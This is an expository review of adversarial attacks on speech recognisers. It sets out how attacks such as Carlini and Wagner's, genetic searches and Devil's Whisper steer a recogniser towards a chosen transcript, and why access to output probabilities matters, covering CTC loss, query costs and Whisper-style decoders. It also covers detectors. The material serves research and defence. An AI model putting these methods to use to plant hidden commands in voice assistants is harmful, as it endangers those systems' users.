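# Sentence-level black-box adversarial attacks on speech recognition and their reliance on output distributions

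## Speech recognisers, attackers' access and the 2020 claim

Automatic speech recognition uses computers to convert recorded speech into text. Voice assistants, dictation software and call-transcription services rely on it, and most current systems use neural networks. An adversarial attack on such a system alters a recording slightly, so that people hear one thing and the machine transcribes another. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which alterations will work, but one who can only submit audio to someone else's service has to search by trial and error. That search works much better when the service returns more than the finished text.

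Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a survey that first appeared in July of that year, classified eighteen attacks on speech and speaker recognition by what each one assumed and achieved. Some of these, which the survey calls indirect optimisation attacks, build the altered clip by querying the target repeatedly and tracking how its answers change. The survey claimed that such attacks had worked only on single words, and that none had made a recogniser output a chosen sentence under black-box access, that is, with no view of the system's insides. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018) came close, but its attack needed the probabilities that the recogniser computes before it settles on a text, so the survey classed it as grey-box. The survey added that indirect optimisation attacks could take hundreds of thousands of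 queries for a single clip, on services that mostly charge per query, and that nobody had shown the clips working except as files fed straight into the recogniser. It left all of these problems to future research.

### The recognition pipeline

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples. At the common rate of 16,000 samples a second, five seconds of speech contain 80,000, and the attacker may alter any of them. The recogniser first picks out the stretches that contain speech and filters out high frequencies. It then cuts the signal into overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long, and reduces each frame to a few acoustic features.

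The most common features, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, take four steps to compute. A Fourier transform measures the energy at each frequency in the frame. A mel filter regroups the frequencies on a scale that follows human hearing. A logarithm imitates the ear's flattened response to loudness. A cosine transform then reduces the result to a small set of coefficients and discards the rest. Engineers designed these steps by hand rather than having the network learn them. The steps also discard information, so two recordings that sound quite different to a person can yield nearly the same features.

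Next, a neural network takes in the features and outputs a probability for every possible symbol in each frame. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this step in DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser that several of the best-known attacks have targeted. DeepSpeech uses 50 frames a second and 28 symbols: the letters a to z, the space, and a blank that stands for "no new letter". Five seconds of audio produce a table of 250 rows and 28 columns, or 7,000 probabilities. This table is the output distribution. The logits are the raw numbers from the network's last layer, before a normalising step makes each row sum to one.

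Decoding turns the table into text. Pick one symbol per frame and you have a path; merge the repeated symbols, drop the blanks, and the path spells something. With a dash for the blank, "ll-o-ck" spells "lock", and so do many other paths. A blank between two identical letters keeps them apart, which is how the machine can write "hello". The probability of a text *p* is the sum over every path that spells it:

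$$\Pr(p \mid y) = \sum_{\pi \to p} \; \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

Here *y* is the output distribution, π is a path that reduces to *p*, and each factor is the probability the network assigned to the path's symbol in frame *i*. This scheme is called connectionist temporal classification (CTC).

Suppose a clip has two frames, and in each the network gives the letter "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. The most likely single path is blank-blank, at 0.36, which spells nothing. Three paths spell "a", with probabilities 0.16, 0.24 and 0.24, for a total of 0.64. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame, so it outputs nothing. Beam search follows many candidate paths and adds the probabilities of those that spell the same text, so it outputs "a". The choice of decoder matters to attackers. When Carlini and Wagner refined their clips against the greedy decoder alone, beam search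 often produced text that was close to the target but did not match it.

Other recognisers also use probabilities to produce transcripts, but in different ways. Kaldi, an open-source toolkit, combines its neural network with a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method. OpenAI's Whisper writes its text piece by piece, computing a probability distribution over the possible next pieces at each step. With any of these systems, an operator who returns only the transcript withholds nearly everything the network computed.

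### Targets and measurements

An adversarial example is a recording *x* plus a disturbance δ, chosen so that the sum sounds like *x* and yet produces a different transcript. If C(·) stands for the transcript that the recogniser outputs and *t* for the text the attacker wants, the problem in its simplest form is

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t$$

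A targeted attack succeeds only if the recogniser outputs the text the attacker chose. An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is wrong in any way. In an example from Abdullah and colleagues, the recording is of the word "lock". Any other output is enough for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack may require "open", which is probably harder to reach than the similar-sounding "clock".

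Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on speech recognition were mostly uninteresting, since making a system misspell a word is of little use. That is a fair view of an attacker who wants a voice assistant to obey a hidden command, but less fair of a caller who wants to defeat automated phone surveillance and only needs the transcript to be garbled.

The strict test of a targeted attack is an exact match between the output and the target. Carlini and Wagner counted a success only when the output contained no misspellings or extra characters. The success rate is the share of clips that pass. A softer measure is the word error rate, which is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn the transcript into a reference text, divided by the number of words in the reference. If the target is "turn off the light" and the machine outputs "turn off light",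 the word error rate is 25 per cent and the exact match fails. A targeted attacker wants a low word error rate measured against the target, while an untargeted attacker wants a high one measured against what the speaker really said. *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, a 2026 paper on untargeted attacks, uses the measure in the second way, counting characters instead of words for Chinese.

The usual measure of how much an attack disturbs the audio is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the carrier audio (the harmless speech or song that the attacker alters) relative to the power of the disturbance:

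$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{carrier}}}{P_{\text{disturbance}}}$$

At an SNR of 10 decibels, the carrier has ten times the power of the disturbance, and at 20 decibels it has a hundred times the power, so a higher SNR means less disturbance. Some papers use a different scale. Carlini and Wagner compare the peaks of the two signals and report the disturbance relative to the carrier, so a quieter disturbance gets a more negative number. Their first attack averaged −31 decibels. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a rival survey by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), lists those results in its SNR column as −15 to −45. A reader who takes these figures as ordinary SNRs will conclude that the noise drowned out the speech, when it was close to inaudible.

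SNR is also an imperfect guide to what people notice. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* that noise that blends into the background can escape attention even at a low SNR, while a short burst can be obvious in a clip whose overall SNR is high.

### The survey's taxonomy

Abdullah and colleagues grade attacks by phoneme (a single distinct unit of sound), word or sentence. They grade both the stretch of audio the attacker has to alter and the stretch of transcript that changes as a result. An attack that changes the whole transcript by altering one phoneme is phoneme-level on the input and sentence-level on the output. For the 2020 claim, only the output level matters. From here on, a sentence-level attack is one whose target output is a whole phrase or sentence rather than one word from a fixed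 list.

The survey classifies attackers by how much they know about five parts of a recogniser: the task, the preprocessing, the feature extraction, the inference network and the decoder. A white-box attacker knows all five, and a grey-box attacker knows some. A black-box attacker knows only the task, for instance that the target transcribes English. The survey's examples of black-box targets are Google's speech service, Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri. A no-box attacker does not know even the task, like a caller who suspects that somebody is transcribing the line but cannot reach the machine.

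The target can return a label, meaning just the transcript, or a probability distribution over the possible labels. For the recording of "lock", the distribution might be LOCK 90 per cent, LOOK 7 per cent and LOKK 3 per cent. The model computes these figures in either case, and the operator decides whether to release them. The operator can also release something in between, such as the transcript and a few runners-up. Of the five commercial speech-to-text services that Zheng and colleagues attacked, Google's and Microsoft's returned a confidence score with the text, while Alibaba's, Tencent's and iFlytek's returned only the text. A confidence score gives far less information than the 7,000 probabilities the model computes for a five-second clip.

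In principle, what an attacker knows about a network is independent of the output they receive, since someone who knows nothing about its design may still receive its probabilities. The 2020 claim conflates the two, because Abdullah and colleagues class the attack by Taori and colleagues as grey-box on the grounds that it needs the output distribution. Their survey is also inconsistent, as one passage counts the same attack as black-box. Its main table lists the word-level attack in *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) as a black-box attack that needs only a label, but the paper defines its target as a function that returns a probability for every word on its list. Read strictly, neither of the two query-based attacks behind the claim worked from a label alone, so the gap in 2020 was larger than the step from words to sentences.

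### Black-box and grey-box in other papers

Papers use "black-box" to mean different things, which makes it risky to compare success rates by label. Taori and colleagues describe a black-box attacker as one with access to "the logits or outputs" of a network, and use "black box" in their title on that basis, though they also remark that a real adversary would get only text from a public interface. Zheng and colleagues tabulate the access required by attacks on speech systems that had been described as black-box up to 2021. Some needed prediction scores or confidence scores, and one attack on speech recognition needed gradients, which normally require full access to the model. Of Zheng and colleagues' own two attacks, one needed the system's final decision and the other needed no response at all.

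Chen and colleagues define the terms by whether the attacker knows all, some or none of the modules. They classify Taori and colleagues' attack as black-box and the word-level attack as white-box, so the two surveys disagree about both.

A narrower use of "black-box" has become more common in work on audio. *PhantomSound* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for attackers who see only the final label, and calls those with access to logits or confidence scores grey-box. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) makes the same distinction. In computer vision, however, *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses "grey-box" for partial knowledge of a model's architecture or training data, with no reference to what the model returns.

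Papers from 2026 still differ on what counts as black-box access. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) counts probabilities as black-box feedback and divides black-box attacks into transfer-based, score-based and decision-based ones. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) treats a small Whisper model "strictly as a black box", meaning that the tester sees only final transcriptions. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), the black-box attacker makes the clip using only a public model, without querying the target.

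From here on the terms have the meanings below, except where a paper's own wider usage is at issue.

| What the attacker has | Term | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| The target's weights and architecture | White-box attack | |
| Probabilities, logits or confidence values for each query | Score access; an attack that needs the output distribution is grey-box | Black-box, score-based, soft-label |
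| The final text for each query | Transcript-only access; black-box attack | Hard-label, decision-only, decision-based |
| No response from the target | Black-box attack | No-box, non-interactive, transfer-based |

A query here is one audio clip submitted to the target, together with the target's response. A surrogate is a model that the attacker holds and attacks in place of the target. Transfer occurs when the resulting clip succeeds against a model that was not used to make it.

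### Scope of the claim

By 2020, attackers could already make a closed speech system transcribe a chosen sentence in several ways, and the survey's own table lists six targeted, sentence-level, black-box attacks. The 2020 claim is easy to misread as denying that such attacks existed.

Three of the attacks, Cocaine Noodles, one version of Hidden Voice Commands, and a 2019 attack by Abdullah and other colleagues, distort a spoken command into noise that people can't make out as words, but keep enough of the acoustic features for the machine to transcribe it. They exploit the information that feature extraction discards, and the 2019 attack needed only about ten queries and a few seconds per clip. Two more are inaudible. DolphinAttack sends commands as ultrasound, and Light Commands shines a modulated laser at the microphone. The survey calls an attack clean if it hides a sentence inside a recording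 that still sounds like ordinary speech or music, and none of these five does that.

The sixth, Devil's Whisper, does. It hides commands in songs, and according to the table it takes about 1,500 queries and works over the air. However, its attackers optimise the clip on their own models, including one they train to imitate the target, rather than on the target itself. Sources conflict here too, as Abdullah and colleagues list the attack as needing only a label, while Zheng and colleagues list it as using confidence scores. Abdullah and colleagues had little faith in surrogates generally, because clips almost never transferred between models in their own experiments, a result that Chen and colleagues dispute.

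The table also has a clean attack that needs no knowledge of the target and about fifteen queries, known as Kenansville. It is untargeted.

That leaves a narrow gap for an attack that starts from a clean carrier, aims for a sentence of the attacker's choosing, and searches on the target system itself using only transcripts. Even there the survey may have missed a candidate, because the 2020 table omits a 2019 evolutionary search by Khare, Aralikatte and Mani that Chen and colleagues include among the targeted black-box attacks. Zheng and colleagues considered that approach ineffective because the word error rate stayed fairly high even after many rounds of search. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner predicted that their white-box method would extend to black-box attacks, as similar methods had for images, and Alzantot and colleagues named whole sentences as an open question.

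## Single-word attacks on a fixed list of commands

In January 2018, Alzantot and colleagues published the word-level attack behind the 2020 claim. Its target is a keyword spotter, a small neural network that detects a handful of words and ignores everything else. A phone runs one continuously to catch phrases such as "Hey Google", and sends audio to a full speech recogniser on a server only after detecting one.

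*Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) describes the dataset used in this attack and most of its successors. Volunteers read single words into their phones and laptops, and Warden's software cut each recording down to its loudest second, which tended to put the word in the middle. The first release had 65,000 clips of 30 short words. The standard test uses ten of those words: "yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop" and "go". The other twenty share an "unknown" class, and background noise goes into a "silence" class, giving the network 12 possible labels, according to *Honk* (2017), a reimplementation of Google's keyword-spotting networks. The network that Alzantot and colleagues attacked labels 90 per cent of clips correctly.

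### The genetic search

Alzantot and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm partly because gradient-based attacks need the derivative of every step between the audio and the output, and they believed that nobody could efficiently differentiate the steps that compute the acoustic features. Carlini and Wagner found a way to do it the same month. The genetic approach remains attractive because it needs only the network's outputs.

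Suppose an attacker wants the network to label a clip of "yes" as "no". The program first makes a set of copies of the clip, called a population, and adds random noise to a random subset of the samples in each copy. It runs every copy through the network and bases the copy's fitness on the probability that the network gives to "no". If the network labels the fittest copy "no", the search ends. Otherwise the program draws two copies as parents, mixes their samples to make a child, and repeats this until it has a full new population. It then mutates the children by adding fresh noise with a very small probability, and returns to the scoring step.

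Fitness affects the search through the draw for parents. The chance that copy *i* wins a given draw is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where *s* is a copy's fitness and *T*, called the temperature, sets how strongly the draw favours the leaders. Suppose that fitness is simply the probability of "no", and that three copies have 2, 3 and 5 per cent. At a temperature of 0.1 their chances are 29, 32 and 39 per cent. At 0.01 they are 4, 11 and 84 per cent. The network still labels all three copies "yes", yet the third one supplies most of the next generation.

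The program may alter only the eight least significant bits of a sample. A 16-bit sample takes a value between −32,768 and 32,767, so this limits the change to 255, which is under 1 per cent of the maximum amplitude. The noise is therefore faint against loud speech but more noticeable in a quiet recording. Alzantot and colleagues do not report a signal-to-noise ratio.

### Success rate and listening study

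The test set had 50 clips of each of the ten command words. The program tried to get each clip labelled as each of the other nine words, which made 4,500 attempts. It succeeded in 87 per cent of them within 500 generations, and the median clip took 37 seconds on a desktop computer with one graphics card. When any wrong label counted as success, every attempt succeeded. Alzantot and colleagues expected a higher targeted rate with more noise or more generations. They did not report how many queries a clip needed.

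Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, reran the attack to generate examples for a detector. They made 20 clips for each of the 90 pairs of words. The network still gave the original label for 128 of the 1,800 clips, so the attack changed the label in 93 per cent of cases. This is consistent with the original result but doesn't confirm it, because they kept every clip that changed the label, whether or not the new label was the chosen word.

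Alzantot and colleagues recruited 23 listeners, who labelled 1,500 successful attack clips without knowing the original or target words. They gave the original word for 89 per cent of the clips, the attacker's word for 0.6 per cent and some other word for 9.4 per cent. The paper's table counts labels, so the 89 per cent is a share of answers, although the paper describes it as the share of participants who were unaffected. It does not measure how many people noticed something wrong.

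The study also had no untouched clips for comparison, so some of the 9.4 per cent may come from poor recordings. *SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar attack on the same dataset and included untouched clips. Its 200 native English speakers recognised 93.5 per cent of untouched clips and 92 per cent of attack clips, and nobody heard the attacker's word. If listeners in the earlier study would have misheard untouched clips at a similar rate, most of their errors would have occurred without the attack. Many people could still hear the noise in *SirenAttack*, where 38.5 per cent of participants called the attack clips a little noisy and another 10.5 per cent called them noisy, though most of these participants did not think the noise was in the recording itself.

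The attacks are easy to disrupt. Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, passed each clip through Speex, a codec for internet calls, and flagged it if the label changed. This check caught 88.5 per cent of the attack clips. An earlier defence they describe rounded every sample to a multiple of 256, which removes the eight bits that the attack alters. It restored the original label for only 63.8 per cent of clips, presumably because a small change can still make a sample round to a different multiple.

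Rajaratnam and Kalita did better by measuring how much random noise it takes to change a clip's label, since attack clips need less than ordinary speech. Their best detector caught 93.5 per cent of attack clips, and 91.8 per cent of the clips it flagged were attacks. However, the test contained nearly as many attack clips as harmless ones, and the figures imply that the detector flagged about 8 per cent of the harmless ones, which would mean many false alarms on a device that is always on. Rajaratnam and Kalita also warn that an attacker who knew about the detector might evade it.

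### A score attack with a label's reputation

The 2020 survey's entry for this attack, which says that it needs only a label, is mistaken. Alzantot and colleagues define the victim as a function

$$f : X \to [0,1]^K$$

where *X* is the set of possible audio files and the *K* outputs are the label probabilities from the network's softmax layer, the one that normalises the logits. The search program uses the label only to decide when to stop. Fitness, and through it the choice of parents, depends on the probabilities.

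Other researchers who worked with the attack read it the same way. Taori and colleagues list its loss as "Softmax" in a comparison with their own attack, and some of the detectors built by Rajaratnam and colleagues use the 12 probabilities that the same network returns. Abdullah and colleagues call the attack by Taori and colleagues grey-box, and by the same test the word-level attack is grey-box too. The survey's error may come from the original paper, which calls its threat model black-box and says the attacker can query "the model results".

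Two later evolutionary attacks on the same kind of target also used more than the label. Du and colleagues define their black-box target as one that returns a confidence value for each candidate class. Ishida and Ono (2020), in *Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, assume that the attacker can see confidence scores.

Du and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that many commercial machine-learning services return such values. That is reasonable for a classification service, but less so for an automated phone menu, where the caller learns only which option the system picked.

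### What one word makes easy

Taori and colleagues attribute their own much lower success rate to the millions of transcripts that a full recogniser can produce, compared with a keyword spotter's predefined set of classes. With 12 labels, an attempt that misses the target can only produce one of the others, and that label may be an intermediate step towards the target. In one example from Du and colleagues, a clip changed from "restart the phone" to "clear notification" before it reached the intended "flashlight on". Some changes are much harder than others. Their search needed 10 iterations to turn "yes" into "stop" and 160 to turn "stop" into "yes".

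The attacker also has a single number to push up. Du and colleagues describe classification as speech recognition with only one frame, and the CTC formula shows what that means. If there is one frame and its symbols are whole words, each word has exactly one path, and that path has exactly one factor. The sum over paths reduces to

$$\Pr(t \mid y) = y_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where *t* is the target word and the *z* values are the logits. Exponentials are always positive, so the target's probability never reaches zero, however confident the network is in another word. Almost any change to the audio moves it a little, and the search can compare two candidates long before either one changes the label.

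Du and colleagues used a slightly different score, the highest confidence among the other labels minus the confidence of the target, so the network outputs the target once the score drops below zero. They minimised it with particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly adjusts each candidate noise towards the best version it has reached so far and the best that any candidate has found. On a keyword network of the same design, this succeeded in 95.25 per cent of attempts, at an average SNR of about 22 decibels. This is only loosely comparable with the 87 per cent, since the noise limits differed and their copy of the network was more accurate, at 96.1 per cent. Raising their noise limit tenfold increased the success rate only from 82 to 90 per cent, so most of these attacks needed only a very low limit.

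Finally, the network gives one answer for the whole one-second clip, so the attacker doesn't have to make particular letters appear in particular frames. Warden noted a similar benefit when preparing the data, because isolated words made exact alignment less important for labelling.

The noise still has to line up with the speech. Ishida and Ono found that noise from the genetic attack quickly lost its effect when they shifted it by a fraction of a second relative to the spoken word. They searched for noise that works at any offset. Their program scored each candidate at nine time lags and tried to lower both the average confidence in the correct word and the spread of that confidence across the lags, because the attack can fail at one offset even when the average is low. For six of the ten words they obtained noise that worked at every lag they tested, up to half a second either way, so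 an attacker could play it on a loop without timing it. The attack was untargeted, so the result does not extend to making the network output a chosen word.

### Whole phrases as fixed classes

The most useful experiment for separating these advantages from the length of the target is also by Du and colleagues. They used text-to-speech software to create 33,000 recordings of eleven commands, from "read email" to "ask capital one to make a credit card payment", and trained six networks to tell the eleven apart. They trained the same six designs, all borrowed from image recognition, on the single-word data. These are the shares of targeted attacks that succeeded, in per cent:

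| Network | Single words | Whole phrases |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 88.10 | 93.75 |
| DenseNet | 86.90 | 89.25 |
| ResNet18 | 87.35 | 90.15 |
| ResNeXt | 90.05 | 92.60 |
| WideResNet18 | 89.25 | 91.05 |
| DPN92 | 83.60 | 90.55 |

Phrases were easier to attack than single words on every network. Some of the difference may come from the data, because the phrases used synthetic voices, which probably vary less than the thousands of volunteers who recorded the single words on their own microphones. Even so, a command as long as nine words did not stop the attacks when it was one of eleven options. These attacks belong with the word-level ones because the network can only choose from its fixed list of phrases. The difficulty of sentence-level attacks therefore seems to come more from open-ended transcription, where the network assembles its text from small pieces, than from the number of words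 the attacker wants.

A classifier might be vulnerable even to an attacker who sees only the label it assigns. Guo and colleagues point out that existing label-only attacks depend on the classifier assigning some label to every input. In their image example, the attacker blends a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat until the label is about to change. None of the three word-level attacks used a similar method.

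Du and colleagues considered directly attacking six full recognisers, including services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They decided against it because these systems returned only a final transcription, which they thought would make an attack with imperceptible noise very difficult, if possible at all. Instead, they submitted 500 clips made to attack one of their own keyword networks and counted how many worked. The success rate was 39.6 per cent on Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, and between 10 and 21.2 per cent on the other five. Their scoring was generous, counting "yeah" as a success when the target was "yes" and "alright" when it was "right".

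## Why a distribution guides the search and a transcript does not

A keyword spotter gives the attacker one probability to increase. A full recogniser computes a table of character probabilities with a row for every audio frame, and the attacker's target text may contain dozens of characters, each of which could fall in many different frames. CTC, the method DeepSpeech uses to sum over these possible alignments, reduces the table to a single score for any text. Changes to the audio can change this score even when the transcript stays the same.

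### The CTC loss

Graves et al. (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, introduced a method for training networks on sequences that nobody has divided into labelled segments. Speech training sets typically pair each recording with its transcript but rarely mark when each letter occurs. A fixed rule, such as one letter for every ten frames, can't supply this timing because people speak at different speeds (Hannun, 2017, *Sequence Modeling With CTC*).

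CTC avoids the problem by never settling on one alignment. It adds up the probabilities of all the paths that spell a text *t* once the machine merges repeats and drops blanks. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

$$\ell(x,t) = -\log \Pr(t \mid y)$$

Here *y* is the output distribution for the recording *x*. The loss is zero if the probability of *t* is 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Engineers train the network by adjusting its weights to lower the loss of the correct transcript, while an attacker adjusts the recording to lower the loss of a wrong one.

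By Hannun's formula, the sum for a text of 50 characters with no doubled letters has on the order of 10⁴⁰ terms, one for each path through 100 frames. The calculation is still quick, because a program can add together all the partial paths that have spelled the same part of the text by the same frame and carry the total forward. That leaves a grid of 100 frames by 101 positions (the 50 characters plus the optional blanks around them), or about 10,000 cells. Every operation in the grid is a sum or a product, so the loss is differentiable.

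Summing over paths also means the attacker doesn't have to specify when each letter of the target should occur in the recording, because an improvement to any path lowers the loss.

### A two-frame example

Suppose a recogniser has two frames and three symbols: a, b and the blank. In both frames the network gives a probability of 0.2 to a, 0.7 to b and 0.1 to the blank. Three paths spell "b", with probabilities 0.49, 0.07 and 0.07, so "b" has a total probability of 0.63 and is the transcript. The attacker wants "a", whose three paths have probabilities 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02. These add up to 0.08, which gives a loss of 2.53.

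Now suppose that a slight change to the audio moves a to 0.25 and b to 0.65 in both frames. The transcript is still "b", but the probability of "a" has risen to 0.1125 and its loss has fallen to 2.18. The table continues in the same direction, with the blank fixed at 0.1:

| a in each frame | b in each frame | Transcript | Probability of "a" | Loss for "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.70 | b | 0.0800 | 2.53 |
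| 0.25 | 0.65 | b | 0.1125 | 2.18 |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | b | 0.1925 | 1.65 |
| 0.44 | 0.46 | b | 0.2816 | 1.27 |
| 0.46 | 0.44 | a | 0.3036 | 1.19 |

An attacker with score access can rank all five recordings and keep the best. With only transcripts, the attacker cannot tell the first four apart, because the transcript changes only at the last step, which lowers the loss by just 0.08.

### Plateaus

Real recognisers behave the same way on a much larger scale. In *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, Biolková and Nguyen (2022) divide the space of possible recordings into regions, one for each transcript. They note that an attacker cannot directly compute or estimate a gradient, the list of slopes that shows which way to move each audio sample, from this discrete output.

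The usual way to estimate a slope without seeing inside a system is a finite difference. The attacker changes one input slightly and measures how much the score moves. For a score *s* and the *i*-th sample of a recording,

$$G_i = \frac{s(x + \epsilon e_i) - s(x)}{\epsilon}$$

where *e* with subscript *i* is a signal that is silent except at sample *i*, and ε is the size of the change. If *s* is the CTC loss, nearly every sample gives a usable number, though often a tiny one. If *s* depends only on the transcript, the result is exactly zero unless the change carries the recording into another region, and a small change to one sample out of 80,000 hardly ever will. Raising ε until the text does change is possible, but a change that large no longer measures the slope at *x*, and a listener may well hear it.

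Zheng and colleagues describe the problem as a large region where the attack fails and a very small one where it succeeds. To deal with this, they start the search with their decision-only objective inside the small region.

The search can score each transcript by its edit distance to the target, which counts the same kinds of change as the word error rate, but in characters instead of words. This works better than checking for an exact match, but the score is coarse. "Turn off the light" has 18 characters, so a transcript of similar length can get only about 19 different scores, and a change to the input that is too small to alter the transcript leaves the score the same.

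Edit distance can also stay the same when the attack makes real progress. In the two-frame example, if the attacker swaps the probabilities of a and b in only the first frame, the transcript changes from "b" to "ab" and the loss for "a" drops from 2.53 to 1.47. Both transcripts are still one edit away from "a".

Trying random noise until it produces the right sentence is not practical. There are about 6 × 10²⁵ strings of 18 letters and spaces, and noise produces some more often than others, but without favouring the attacker's choice. Loud noise can cause many errors in a transcript, but it does not direct them towards a chosen sentence. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, mixed speech with white noise of equal power and found that the word error rate of OpenAI's Whisper models ranged from 33 per cent for the largest to 93 per cent for the smallest multilingual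 one.

An untargeted attacker has a far easier task, since any change to the transcript counts as success. Biolková and Nguyen exploit this by measuring how far a recording can move in a given direction before its transcript changes. That distance varies smoothly with the direction, so an optimiser can search for the direction that minimises it. Their method looks for any mistranscription, so it doesn't help an attacker who wants a particular sentence.

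### The price of a full gradient

Even with the loss available, estimating a gradient by finite differences takes many queries, because each audio sample needs its own. Taori and colleagues count 80,000 queries for one gradient on a five-second clip at 16 kHz. Their genetic search avoids most of these queries by using the CTC loss only to rank candidates.

An attack also needs many gradients. The white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner takes up to 5,000 steps and recalculates the gradient at each one. Copying it with full finite differences would take up to 400 million queries for one clip. With transcript-only access, the 80,000 queries for the first step would return nearly identical transcripts.

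### Following the loss with exact gradients

An attacker who holds the model needs no queries, because one backward pass through the network and the feature extraction gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every sample. Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack on DeepSpeech worked this way. It solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

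The first term keeps the disturbance δ quiet, the second moves the recogniser's output towards the target, and *c* sets the balance between them. The constraint caps the peak of δ relative to the peak of the recording. Each time the program finds a disturbance that works, it lowers the cap τ and searches again, until it can find no more.

The test used 100 clips from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten wrong transcriptions as targets for each. Every attempt produced the exact target, with the disturbance 31 decibels below the speech on average. One clip took about an hour on a single graphics card. Each extra character in the target made the disturbance roughly 0.1 decibels louder. Longer recordings were easier to alter. Carlini and Wagner suggest this is partly because a longer recording contains more sounds, so the attacker can silence the unwanted ones and keep something close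 to the target.

The attack also made the recogniser output 50 characters a second, the most it can at 50 frames a second, with a disturbance of −18 decibels. Clips of classical music needed more steps, up to 20,000, and a disturbance of −20 decibels. Making the recogniser output nothing was easiest, with a disturbance under −45 decibels.

They tried calculating the gradient once and taking a single large step in that direction, a shortcut that works on images. The loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off, short of the target. A query-based attacker therefore can't make one good estimate of the gradient and reuse it. In the same experiment the transcript matched the target only once the loss was below 10, so an attacker who could only check for a match would have seen no progress before that.

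Minimising the CTC loss, however, adds more noise than necessary. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", lowering the loss corrects the X but also makes the A, B and C more certain, which requires extra noise. The second version of Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps the path that the first version found and stops raising a symbol's probability once it is the most likely symbol in its frame. It also weights the characters separately, because some are harder to produce than others. These changes lowered the average disturbance to −38 decibels. They need the probabilities for each frame, so an attacker who received only the total loss could not use them.

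Carlini and Wagner's clips failed when played through a loudspeaker, and speech recognition has largely moved on from networks like DeepSpeech, but their method of minimising a loss to reach a target transcript is still in use. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, attacked 13 current open models with full access to their weights. For each model, they computed one sound of about a second that works when played before any speech, rather than altering a whole recording. On the five models that use CTC, they minimised the CTC loss, as Carlini and Wagner had. The sounds made these five models begin the transcript with a chosen phrase and then transcribe the real speech in 94 to 99.9 per cent of attempts.

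### When each token depends on the last

CTC treats the frames as independent of each other once the audio is given. Hannun illustrates the drawback with a speaker who says "triple A", which can also be written as "AAA". If the first letter is A, the second should almost certainly be A and not r, but a CTC network cannot make one depend on the other. The assumption helps an attacker because a fixed recording has one fixed table of probabilities for each frame, and an attacker who has that table can compute the loss of any text.

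*End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) surveys other designs that drop the assumption. Transducers keep the blank and the sum over paths but make each symbol depend on the text so far. Attention-based encoder-decoders have no explicit alignment. Their encoder converts the recording into a sequence of vectors, and the decoder generates the text piece by piece from those vectors and the pieces already generated.

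Whisper is an encoder-decoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet, and they describe its decoder as a language model conditioned on audio. Its pieces, called tokens, are fragments of text, plus special markers for the start, the language, the task (transcription or translation) and the end. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) sets out the formula for the next token's probability, which depends on the earlier tokens, on the encoder's representation *h* of the speech and on any prompt *c*. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text, so the loss becomes

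$$\ell(x,t) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1},\, h,\, c)$$

This is the cross-entropy, which attackers usually divide by the number of tokens *n*. It does not sum over paths, because the tokens are not aligned to frames.

The output distribution therefore has one row of probabilities at the first step, but a different row at the second step for each possible first token. The number of possible rows multiplies with each later step, so the distribution is no longer a single table. Suppose the target is "turn off", and the recogniser gives "play" 0.6 and "turn" 0.3 as the first token. The probability of "off" is 0.5 after "turn" but 0.01 after "play". Leaving the end marker aside, the target has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and a loss of 1.90.

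A recogniser that always takes the most likely token will output "play" and compute only the probabilities for the token after "play". If an attacker multiplies the 0.3 for "turn" by the 0.01 that the next target token has after "play", the negative log of the product gives a loss of 5.81. This is wrong because the second probability should be the one that follows "turn". To get it, the attacker has to make the decoder continue from "turn", which requires an interface that accepts a forced beginning. One query that returns the output distribution is enough to score any target with a CTC model, but with an encoder-decoder it gives the right probabilities only up to and including the first position where the transcript differs from the target.

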